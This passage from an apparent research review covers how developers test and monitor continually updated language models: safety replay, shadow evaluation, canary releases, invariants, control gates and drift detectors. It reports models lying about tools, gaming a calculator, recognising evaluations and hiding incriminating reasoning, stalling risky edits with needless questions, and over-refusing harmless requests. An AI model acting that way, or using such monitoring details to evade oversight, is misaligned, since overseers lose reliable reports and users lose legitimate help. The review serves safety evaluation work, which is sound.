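Replay means mixing stored examples of old behaviour into new training. Qi and colleagues tried a simple version with GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding up to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data. This reduced the rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to around 20–22%, still far above the original model's 5.5%.

A later method does much better on a single update. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested Dark Experience Replay (DER), which stores harmful requests together with z, the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. Training then minimises

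error on the new task + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is the changing model's scores for stored request x, and λ sets how much weight the old behaviour gets. The model therefore has to match the safe model's whole pattern of preferences as well as the refusal itself. After maths training, a safety-trained Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate of 66.0% with plain fine-tuning and 0.5% with DER, using only 250 stored examples. Elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier behaviour, left it at 44.8%.

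DER reduced maths accuracy from 24.8% to 22.0%. In a harder version of the experiment, where a tenth of the training data was harmful, DER also made the model too cautious. It refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. A suite that tests only harmful requests would record this extra caution as an improvement.

Replay works less well over a sequence of updates. In the table above, adding 10% safety data to every update slowed the decline, but the score still fell to 50.9 after five updates. SafeAnchor did better by steering each update away from the directions in weight space that matter most for safety. It also tests the model on 200 harmful requests after each update and retrains it on safety examples if refusals fall more than 5% below the original rate. In the main experiments this retraining ran after only three of 15 updates,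 so most of the protection came from restricting the updates.

Once a test has found the problem, a small number of safety examples can repair it. Guo, Chen and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to zero with ten safety examples after the 100-example update, and with 50 after the 5,000-example update. In one damaged model, making each answer begin with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%, which suggests that the training had overridden the refusals without erasing them.

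### Frozen models go out of date too

These results seem to favour freezing the model. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, a position paper, argue that freezing only hides the problem because the world goes on changing. They give four reasons:

- a system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation service alters its users' tastes;
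- the surroundings change anyway, through seasons, wear or new regulations;
- people change what they want from the system;
- situations arise that its training did not contain.

They also answer the objection that a fixed model is safer because developers can test it exhaustively. In their view, a fixed model will either degrade unsafely or need people to intervene, and both carry risks.

The premise that frozen models decay is sound, but the evidence for it mostly concerns usefulness. Behdin and colleagues cite two commercial examples. Continued learning led Cursor Tab to make 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, and Lyft's continually learning system for matching drivers with riders brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Both examples show that learning helped, but showing that a frozen model decays requires running one and measuring it over time.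 The paper does this with a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, and the fixed controller eventually fails while the learning one keeps working. This demonstrates the mechanism in a simulation designed to change, but it is weak evidence of how fast a frozen language model becomes unsafe.

Test results also go out of date differently for a frozen language model than for one that learns. If a developer reruns an old suite on frozen weights under the same settings, the scores will be the same apart from random variation. The result can still become a worse guide to real use as new attacks and uses appear, which weakens the assumptions of coverage and resemblance. Changing the settings can have a similar effect. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off because safety can change with the mode even when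 the weights do not.

Continued learning would solve this only if the feedback included information about safety. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems with a trustworthy reward signal, but accepted code suggestions provide almost no information about refusals. A model that learns from them faces the same new attacks as a frozen one, and its refusals may also be drifting. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep testing frozen models, but only weak evidence that learning models are safer. Behdin and colleagues also recommend continuous validation and a fallback policy in case the learning model misbehaves.

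### The life of a test result

We can measure how long a test result stays valid by counting the updates a model can undergo before its score falls by more than the tolerated loss δ. With δ set at five points, the refusal score stayed within this limit after one update in only four of the 16 combinations that Seth and colleagues tested, and three of those four used maths data. In the five-subject sequence, the safety score fell more than five points below its original value after the first update, both with ordinary LoRA and with 10% safety data. With SafeAnchor, it stayed within the limit for two updates.

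Nobody can convert these counts into days for a commercial product. The experiments trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and open models of at most 8 billion weights on prepared answers. Cursor's Composer learned from live use instead, and one of its five-hour updates might change behaviour more or less than training on 5,000 medical questions does.

None of these studies follows a deployed model through its updates. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) comes closer than most by examining fine-tuned models that others had published on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. But it selected well-documented models, including some deliberately trained on harmful data or to stop refusing, so its sample cannot give a rate for ordinary updates. Cursor's published figures for Composer do not cover refusals. A developer that has kept its old checkpoints could measure the decline directly by running the same safety suite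 on each.

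## Can a candidate update be tested on live traffic before users see it?

In shadow evaluation, the developer runs a candidate model on copies of real requests and doesn't show users its answers. Somebody has to choose a regression suite's requests in advance, but shadow evaluation doesn't require anyone to guess which requests will cause trouble. It helps most with the assumption of resemblance, that real use is enough like the tests. OpenAI has published results from replaying more than a million conversations this way.

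### From a real request to a decision

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) puts any change to a model through four stages: a check on fixed prompts, shadow traffic, release to a small share of users, and full release. The shadow stage has five steps:

1. The developer samples recent requests, each with the conversation that led up to it.
2. Software removes names, account details and other personal data.
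3. The deployed model and the candidate answer the same requests under the same settings.
4. Rules, a model acting as judge, or people score each pair of answers. A rule can check whether code compiles, but spotting flattery takes a judge.
5. The developer promotes, holds or rejects the candidate.

Using the same requests for both models makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose that out of 100,000 requests, the deployed model fails on 200 and the candidate on 240, and both fail on 180 of the same requests. The candidate then fails on 60 requests that the deployed model handles, and the deployed model fails on 20 that the candidate handles. The candidate has 40 more failures, with a standard error of √(60 + 20), or about 9, so the 95% interval runs from about 22 to 58. If the models had answered different requests, the standard error would be √(200 + 240), or about 21, and the interval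 would include zero.

The developer can also use the interval to decide whether to promote the candidate. If it tolerates up to 50 extra failures per 100,000, it promotes a candidate whose whole interval lies below 50 and rejects one whose whole interval lies above. Here the interval includes 50, so the developer holds the candidate and collects more requests. *PEAR* (2026) describes an industrial search system that also uses confidence intervals to decide promotion. The system compares versions first on the same stored requests, then on separate groups of duplicated live requests, so the second comparison loses the benefit of pairing.

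Stored requests are quicker to use because the developer doesn't have to wait for them to arrive. Copies of live requests are more current and also test whether the candidate can handle the real load.

### What OpenAI found by replaying conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation. OpenAI takes a ChatGPT conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the candidate write the next response. A grader model checks the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the rate of misbehaviour in these responses to forecast the rate in real use, then compares the two after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

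The researchers compared the replay with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave, which is close to an ordinary regression suite. The replay did better only when the change in misbehaviour was large. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the suite in seven. For smaller changes, the replay was right in eight of 14 cases and the suite in nine.

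The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

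OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its replay's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. The replay predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple. Its forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool to do sums while behaving as though it had searched the web, was too low by a factor of 21.

OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered. Williams and colleagues add that they improved the method and revised the forecasts after the release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The test was therefore blind, but OpenAI did not have these exact forecasts when it decided to release the model.

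Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have predicted its behaviour about as well overall as the replay did. The replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. An update made every five hours probably changes most behaviours even less than a new release does, so for most updates a replay would add little to the previous figures. It would be useful mainly for catching the occasional update that changes something a lot.

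A replay might, for example, catch Composer's habit of asking questions to put off risky edits, which resembles the needless requests for confirmation in the table. The replay would give two versions the same request and compare how often each edits code.

To find the source of their forecast errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Its behaviour in the replay should have matched its behaviour in use, so any gap came from the replay. These gaps explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. A developer can repeat this check by running the deployed model in every shadow test. If the deployed model misbehaves much less in the test than in service, a good result for the candidate is weak evidence that it will behave well in service.

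### How many requests a clean result needs

The earlier calculation for 500 malware refusals works for any number n of independent requests. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the value that makes a clean result 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 requests, a developer needs 300,000 requests without a failure. For one in a million, the developer needs three million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a behaviour that rare may still occur thousands of times a day in a large service.

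Even a good model may need more than 300,000 requests to meet a limit of one failure in 100,000. A model that fails once in a million requests has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs about 474,000 requests in total to meet the same limit.

Whether 300,000 requests fit inside Cursor's five-hour cycle depends mostly on how much work each one takes. A service with 10 million requests a day receives about two million in five hours, which is more than enough. But the developer must first collect the data and train the candidate on it. If that leaves one hour for testing, the candidate must produce 83 answers a second, compared with 116 for the whole service. For short chat answers this is expensive but possible. For coding tasks that take ten minutes each, the developer would need to run 50,000 sessions at once.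 People could not score the answers in time, since at one minute each the work would take 5,000 hours.

A developer that can spare only 5% of its serving capacity for that hour would test about 20,000 requests, enough to rule out failure rates above roughly one in 7,000. Pooling 15 such updates gives 300,000 requests, but this bounds only the average failure rate across the 15 versions, so one version could still fail on 15 of every 100,000 requests.

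Errors by the judge add to the work. If a judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it will produce about 300 false alarms in 300,000 requests that someone has to check. If it detects only 80% of real failures, the developer needs 375,000 clean requests for the same bound.

Finding a failure that nobody has defined is harder still, because an auditor has to notice a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would recognise a new misbehaviour once it had appeared ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, the audit could then find any that occurred at least 2.9 times in 100,000 from a sample of 700,000 conversations. For a known failure with a perfect judge, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.4 in 100,000 from the same sample. The one new misbehaviour they knew of in this period was calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Their audit would have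 found it before release, but it was fairly common, so this is little evidence that the audit would find rarer ones.

### Sampling more of the risky requests

A developer can reduce the number of requests by sampling more heavily where it expects trouble. In stratified sampling, it divides the traffic into groups and decides how many requests to take from each. It then has to weight the results by each group's real share of traffic:

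overall failure rate = sum over groups of W × f/n

where W is the group's share of traffic, n the number of requests sampled from it and f the number of failures among them.

In the earlier example, one request in 10,000 asks for malware, so a random sample of 20,000 would contain about two malware requests. The developer instead samples 2,000 malware requests and 18,000 others. The candidate complies with 20 of the malware requests and fails on none of the others. The weighted estimate is 0.0001 × 20/2,000, or one failure in a million requests. Without the weights, the estimate would be 20/20,000, or one in 1,000.

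The developer now has a fairly good estimate of the failure rate on malware requests, but its estimate for other requests has not improved. With 18,000 ordinary requests, it can rule out only failure rates above about one in 6,000. Collecting 2,000 malware requests takes two days at 10 million requests a day, so most of them would have to come from storage.

Software also has to sort the requests. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most useful data for safety evaluation. If such a tool misses a risky request, the request stays in the ordinary group, of which the developer samples only a small share.

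Developers can also sample risky answers instead of risky requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws answers from a model that is more likely to cause harm, then multiplies each result by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that answer. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, build the riskier model from the checkpoints before and after a safety update. At each step they adjust the probability of the next token:

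log p_risky = log p_before + α(log p_before − log p_after) − a normalising term

A larger α moves the model further in the direction opposite to the update. One test used Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to compare secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. Two thousand ordinary samples typically contained no failures, and directly measuring the failure rates before and after the update took a few hundred thousand samples. With up to about 1,000 labelled answers, the method could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

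A developer that trains every five hours has the necessary checkpoints. However, the method measures one specified failure on given prompts, and it requires a way to make that failure common. Reichherzer and colleagues could do this by reversing their training, because it was meant to suppress the failure. An update based on users' reactions has no such aim, so reversing it may not make the failure more common.

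### What a replay leaves out

The user never replies to the candidate, so a shadow test usually ends after one answer. Any earlier answers also came from the older model. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, so the missing turns may matter little for most of the failures they count. They could matter more for harm that builds up over a conversation. The forecast for emotional reliance, which includes encouraging harmful dependency, was 10.6 per 100,000 responses, while the real figure was 32.1. Nobody has established that the missing turns caused the difference.

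T use is a more immediate problem. If a coding agent deletes files or sends messages, a shadow copy could repeat those actions. Blocking them prevents the harm but gives the candidate error messages that it would not receive in deployment. OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the tools' responses. To make the responses realistic, the researchers give that model the original session, the codebase as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

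They tested the simulation with 120,000 sessions from employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A model based on GPT-5.4 had to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the added information and 49.5% of the time with all of it. Guessing would give 50%. The sessions came only from work for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, so the result may not extend to agents that mostly use outside services.

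Judges are another source of error, and replacing one can change the scores even if the model stays the same. OpenAI had to recompute GPT-5's results on its Challenging Prompts after its graders changed. A developer that replaces its judge should therefore use the new one to rescore stored answers from the reference model. OpenAI's graders also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to detect deception. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. A judge that reads this reasoning could therefore report fewer failures even if the model had not improved.

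Privacy rules limit which requests a developer can use. For the ChatGPT study, OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, enterprise customers and traffic from other companies' software. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about those uses, which include much professional work.

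Outside evaluators usually cannot see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and in 63.9% of comparisons the replay correctly identified which of two models would behave better. An independent auditor could use this as a rough check on a major release, but it is too imprecise to detect the small changes between frequent updates.

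### Letting a few users try the update

A canary release gives the update to a small share of users and compares their results with everyone else's. An A/B test also compares two groups, but it assigns users at random to measure which version they prefer or use more successfully. Both record what people do after the first answer, which a shadow test cannot do, and both expose some people to any faults in the update.

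Common practice is much too slow for a model updated every five hours. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed prompt to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. Composer could go through five to ten versions in that time. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (2025) describes a staged release for models that guard other models against attacks. The release includes a shadow stage and takes several days to weeks. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes a 10% canary with automatic rollback, which speeds up the response to a fault but not its detection.

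In the example service, a 5% canary handles about 104,000 requests in five hours. If none failed, the canary would rule out failure rates above about one in 35,000. If the update causes one extra failure in 10,000 requests, canary users would encounter about ten extra failures in that time, compared with about 208 if everyone had the new version. Ten may still be too many where a single failure could injure someone. For high-risk clinical software, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests first running the model beside the existing workflow and recording its outputs without acting on them.

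Users' reactions are also an incomplete measure, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. A shadow test with a judge for sycophancy could have caught that fault, but it can't measure whether people will find the new answers useful, so a developer would want both the shadow test and users' reactions.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that traffic can change while a canary is running, and that the events that prompted an update may also have corrupted it. Comparing the two groups over the same hours deals with changing traffic but not with corruption. If fake accounts have been rating bad answers highly, the model learns from those ratings, and the same accounts can make the update look successful in the canary. The developer therefore needs some tests that don't depend on user feedback.

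In Cursor's loop, the live version is already partly an experiment. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Composer, told Sequoia Capital that training on real users effectively means running A/B tests, so a model has to be fairly good before that training starts. Cassano added that Cursor was trying to update the model more often, but would have to update it less often later, as it took on longer tasks. Longer intervals would leave more time for testing, though each test would also take longer.

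### Do real requests stop a model recognising a test?

Models can often tell ordinary tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues in the traditional tests were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

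GPT-5.2 also reasoned about oversight, such as how it would be graded, in 62–76% of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. OpenAI says that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results.

A replay can also give the shadow copy exactly the same input as the deployed model, and for a single answer, a model's behaviour depends on its input. If the candidate misclassifies a real request as a test and behaves more carefully, it will do the same after release, so its measured failure rate for that request will still be correct.

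The argument fails once the inputs differ from live traffic. A model could detect a replay from an old date, a missing attachment or an implausible tool response, and a long coding session may contain hundreds of such clues. Cassano described Composer detecting simulated computers during this kind of work. A model based on GPT-5.4 did not detect OpenAI's tool simulator, but a newer model might detect differences that it missed.

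GPT-6 Astra gives reason to expect this problem to grow. Transformer reports that Astra expressed much more awareness of being evaluated than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this made its tests much less useful. OpenAI compared the two models in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

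That improvement is much smaller than the one in a constructed test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that misbehaviour fell from 55.4% for Sol to zero for Astra in a test with a planted temptation, but only by a factor of two to three in realistic work settings. Astra may have recognised the planted temptation, or its training may have covered similar situations. Either way, a developer that had run only the constructed test would have concluded that the misbehaviour was gone, even though it still occurred in the replayed work.

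## Which behaviours can be watched while the model changes?

A developer who can't run a full suite on every update can instead check a few behavioural invariants, which are properties that every version of the model must keep. The standard is fixed, so if the model must refuse 95% of malware requests, it doesn't matter how many its predecessor refused.

### Four kinds of invariant

| Kind | Example | Work per update |
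|---|---|---|
| Rule on a single output or action | A coding agent never deletes files outside its project folder | None, if software checks each live action |
| Relation between outputs | A reworded request gets the same decision | At least two answers per test case |
| Rate over many outputs | The model refuses at least 95% of malware requests | Hundreds of answers or more |
| Internal feature | The activity linked to refusal still appears when a request is harmful | One pass per prompt with no written answer, plus recalibration |

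Software can prevent even the first violation of a rule by checking each action before it happens. But someone has to state the rule precisely enough for software to apply it, which is easy for a rule against deleting files but hard for one against flattery.

Testing relations between a model's answers is useful when nobody knows the right answer. To test a credit-risk assistant, a developer could submit the same loan application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the decisions. These tests miss any fault that affects both answers equally. For example, a model that has stopped refusing requests would pass a test of whether it treats reworded malware requests consistently, because it would comply with all of them.

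Rates measure behaviour that varies from one answer to the next, and they usually need limits in both directions. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B on three tasks in turn, mixing in examples of refusals and of normal answers to harmless requests. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 52.1% to 1.0%. But the model refused 66.4% of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, up from 13.0%.

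The tests used 240 harmful prompts and 750 harmless ones, so repeating them after an update requires generating 990 answers. With 240 prompts, the 95% interval around a rate near 50% is about six percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect a small loss from one update.

### Rules that hold whatever the weights are

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies rules on actions to Antahkarana, open-source software that sits between a model and its tools. The model proposes an action, and a control layer scores its risk. If the control layer approves the action, it issues a token valid only for that action, and the tools do nothing without one.

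Soni checked three properties by machine:

- no action reaches a tool without a matching, unexpired token issued in the same time step;
- after a supervisor pauses or kills an agent, the agent does nothing in any later time step;
- no token works twice.

A program checked all 291 reachable states of a simplified model of the control logic and found no violation.

A faulty checker could report the same result, so Soni also built three broken versions of the logic, each allowing one forbidden move. The checker caught all three and returned the shortest path to each violation: four steps to bypass the token, eight to act after a pause and five to reuse a token. The broken versions stay in the test suite, so a test will fail if a later change stops the checker from detecting these violations. A developer could do the same with a behavioural suite by keeping a checkpoint trained to write malware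 and confirming that the suite still fails it.

None of the three properties depends on the model's weights, so learning can't break them, but they also can't show whether the model's judgement has changed. The function that scores risk is outside the proof. If it rates a harmful action as safe, the action gets a valid token and all three properties still hold. The proof also covers only the simplified logic, not the actual code. Soni tries to keep the two consistent by replaying recorded runs through the simplified version.

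A later release of Antahkarana uses the same method to decide which changes to the system to accept. A change must bring a strict, verified gain and survive simulated attacks, and the system can't edit these criteria. Soni checked the acceptance gate's logic on all 72 possible inputs. In a trial, a small model's accuracy rose from 20% to 70%, while the gate rejected a candidate that had only become more confident. The controls added 0.021 milliseconds to a request that took about 270. Soni acknowledges having both developed and tested the software. The gate also depends on the coverage of the test that verifies the gain.

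### Alarms for any change at all

Some monitors detect only that the model has changed, without checking any invariant. They are mainly for outsiders, such as a company that uses a hosted model through an API and has to trust the provider not to alter it.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens. These wobble slightly even when the model is fixed, partly because other users' requests share the same hardware. The method therefore compares averages from an earlier and a later set of samples:

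S = average over tokens i of | āᵢ(earlier) − āᵢ(later) |

where āᵢ is the average log probability of token i. To judge whether S is large, the method shuffles all the samples into two random groups many times and recalculates it. If shuffling rarely produces a value as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. It fine-tunes the weights, trains a LoRA adapter, deletes weights or adds random noise, in graded amounts. The method can detect the smallest fine-tuning change, which is one training step on one conversation. Across five open models, it scored an altered version higher than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for an algebra test and 67% for a method that compares written answers. LoRA changes were hard for every method to detect. In one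 small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning.

Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for comparing written answers, hence the claimed thousandfold saving. But the $0.14 covers only one request an hour, and the benchmark test used ten samples on each side, so detecting a change would take hours. In a trial on 189 live API endpoints lasting more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues compared neighbouring 24-hour windows and found 37 suspected changes, but none of the providers they contacted confirmed any.

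In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (February 2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detect model changes without log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their method looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. At temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, a model should always choose the likelier token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny differences in computation make the reply alternate. Even a very small update can break the tie, after which only one of the two replies appears.

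The method finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that get different replies. Each test then needs only five prompts, with three replies to each. After a single fine-tuning step, an altered model outscored an unaltered one 87% of the time. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the best earlier one that uses only text. Over 23 days, it found eight changes among 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

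This sensitivity is a drawback for a model that is supposed to change. An alarm that detects one training step would probably go off for each of Composer's roughly 34 possible versions a week, whether the update fixed a bug or removed refusals. The size of S doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures only the change in the reply to "x". With updates every five hours, each 24-hour window would also mix about five versions.

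The alarms are still useful between updates, when the weights should not change. Comparing file checksums can confirm that a server holds the tested checkpoint, but it misses faults in the software that runs it. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at the peak.

### Watching the mechanism inside the model

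The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal remain intact after each update, an approach it calls differential interpretability. It argues that checking perhaps 50 known features would take less work than sampling an endless range of prompts, that the checks could run on every batch of updates, and that a mechanism might decay before behaviour changes, which would give early warning. The initiative acknowledges that the tools don't exist yet, but several experiments now provide evidence on whether they could work.

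The first difficulty is knowing what to watch. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for refusal circuits, small groups of neurons that can produce refusals on their own. In three models they found circuits containing under 1% of the parameters, and switching one off removed almost all refusals. But circuits found in separate searches of the same checkpoint overlapped by only 26% on average. When they followed Llama-3-8B through safety training, the overlap between circuits from neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%, even though each search started from the previous circuit. A monitor that tracked only one circuit could therefore report serious damage while training was strengthening refusals.

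Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a simpler measure, the "refusal direction". They averaged the model's activations (the numbers a network computes while producing an answer) at one layer over 112 harmful prompts, did the same for 112 harmless ones, and took the difference. They then measured how closely this direction in each trained model matched the original, where 1 means no rotation. The table gives averages over three task orders for Mistral-7B.

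| Training | Match with original direction | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 52.1% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% |
| Tasks, plus matching the original model's token scores on stored examples | 0.976 | 46.7% |
| Tasks, plus examples of refusals and normal answers | 0.718 | 1.0% |

The refusal direction rotated by almost the same amount in the most harmful model and the least harmful one. On Llama-3-8B, deleting the direction removed 69% of the original model's refusals, but only 6% of the refusals of the model trained with the refusal examples. The trained model still refused nearly every harmful request, but its refusals no longer depended much on the direction. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that drift in refusal representations accompanies the loss of safety during fine-tuning. Drift can also accompany a gain in safety, so that finding does not by itself make drift a good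 warning sign.

The choice of layer can also mislead. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) examines attacks that fine-tune a model on a few samples. When the number of samples rose from 50 to 100, the bulk of the weight change moved deeper in all four models, but the refusal transition was still measured at the same layer.

Other researchers track many features at once with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into thousands of parts, some of which people can interpret. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) runs every checkpoint through one fixed autoencoder and records how strongly and how often each feature responds. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the original model's autoencoders to find which features fine-tuning disrupts. Reusing autoencoders takes fairly little computation, but one trained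 on the original model may represent later versions inaccurately. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) instead uses crosscoders, which learn one set of features from several checkpoints together and so need activations from each. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) warns that even these features are approximations. For now, such methods seem better suited to explaining a change that a behavioural test has found than to deciding whether to release an update.

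Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations to flag harmful requests, for instance, are closer to practical use. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, then updated the models without retraining the probes. Duan scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one, or the equivalent for other targets. The score fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases after LoRA-type fine-tuning, but in under 4% after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. It fell most for probes that detect private information and least for those that detect refusal. Newly trained probes typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, so the information was mostly still in the activations, but in a different place.

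A guardrail probe can keep a good AUC while its error rates change sharply, because AUC doesn't depend on where the developer sets the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model. When the base version of Mistral-7B was replaced with the version trained to follow instructions, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by only 0.0058. Between two later Mistral releases, the share of harmful prompts caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, and a developer could easily mistake the smaller number of flagged prompts for a sign that the model had become safer.

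To correct the false-alarm rate after an update, the developer rescores about 1,000 stored harmless prompts and resets the threshold so that it flags 1% of them. This check is small enough to run after every five-hour update. In the first part of the study, it brought false alarms back to the target in all nine cases, most of which were large updates that turned a base model into one that follows instructions. In a second group of nine, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, the false-alarm rate stayed within a factor of two in six cases.

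The best evidence for internal monitoring comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. Every ten training steps, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured its internal state along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A predictor fitted to earlier runs with known behaviour then estimated the rate of harmful answers from the seven measurements. It missed four of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged five of 251 safe ones. Reducing the seven measurements to their main direction of drift raised the misses to 41.

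These results support the argument about cost much more than the one about early warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the danger threshold four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and afterwards four times. The alarm did give some advance signal, since all five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous.

The predictor also needs recalibrating when conditions change. When calibrated on LoRA runs, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints in training that changed all the weights. When calibrated on models of 7 to 9 billion weights, it missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and recalibration cut the miss rate to 16.4%. It also failed on models already misaligned at the start. Nghiem and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which is how Composer learns.

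They recommend using the monitor to decide when to run a full behavioural test, which fits the evidence better than using it as a release gate. At 34 versions a week, a 2% false-alarm rate would cause about one unnecessary test every ten days. That is tolerable for one monitor, but a developer watching dozens of invariants would need a way to control false alarms across all of them.

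## How can a monitor that never stops keep false alarms rare?

Any test with a 5% false-alarm rate will, if a developer repeats it often enough, raise an alarm about a model that has nothing wrong with it. If the developer ran one independent test on each of Composer's roughly 34 versions a week and every version was fine, the chance of at least one false alarm that week would be

1 − 0.95³⁴ ≈ 0.83

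With 50 invariants to watch, there would be about 85 false alarms a week.

The same error arises when a developer keeps adding data to one test and checks the result each time. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined what it calls the industry default for monitoring an AI judge, a z-test (a check of whether an average has moved) repeated on a rolling window with every new observation. On streams of scores where nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm 75% of the time.

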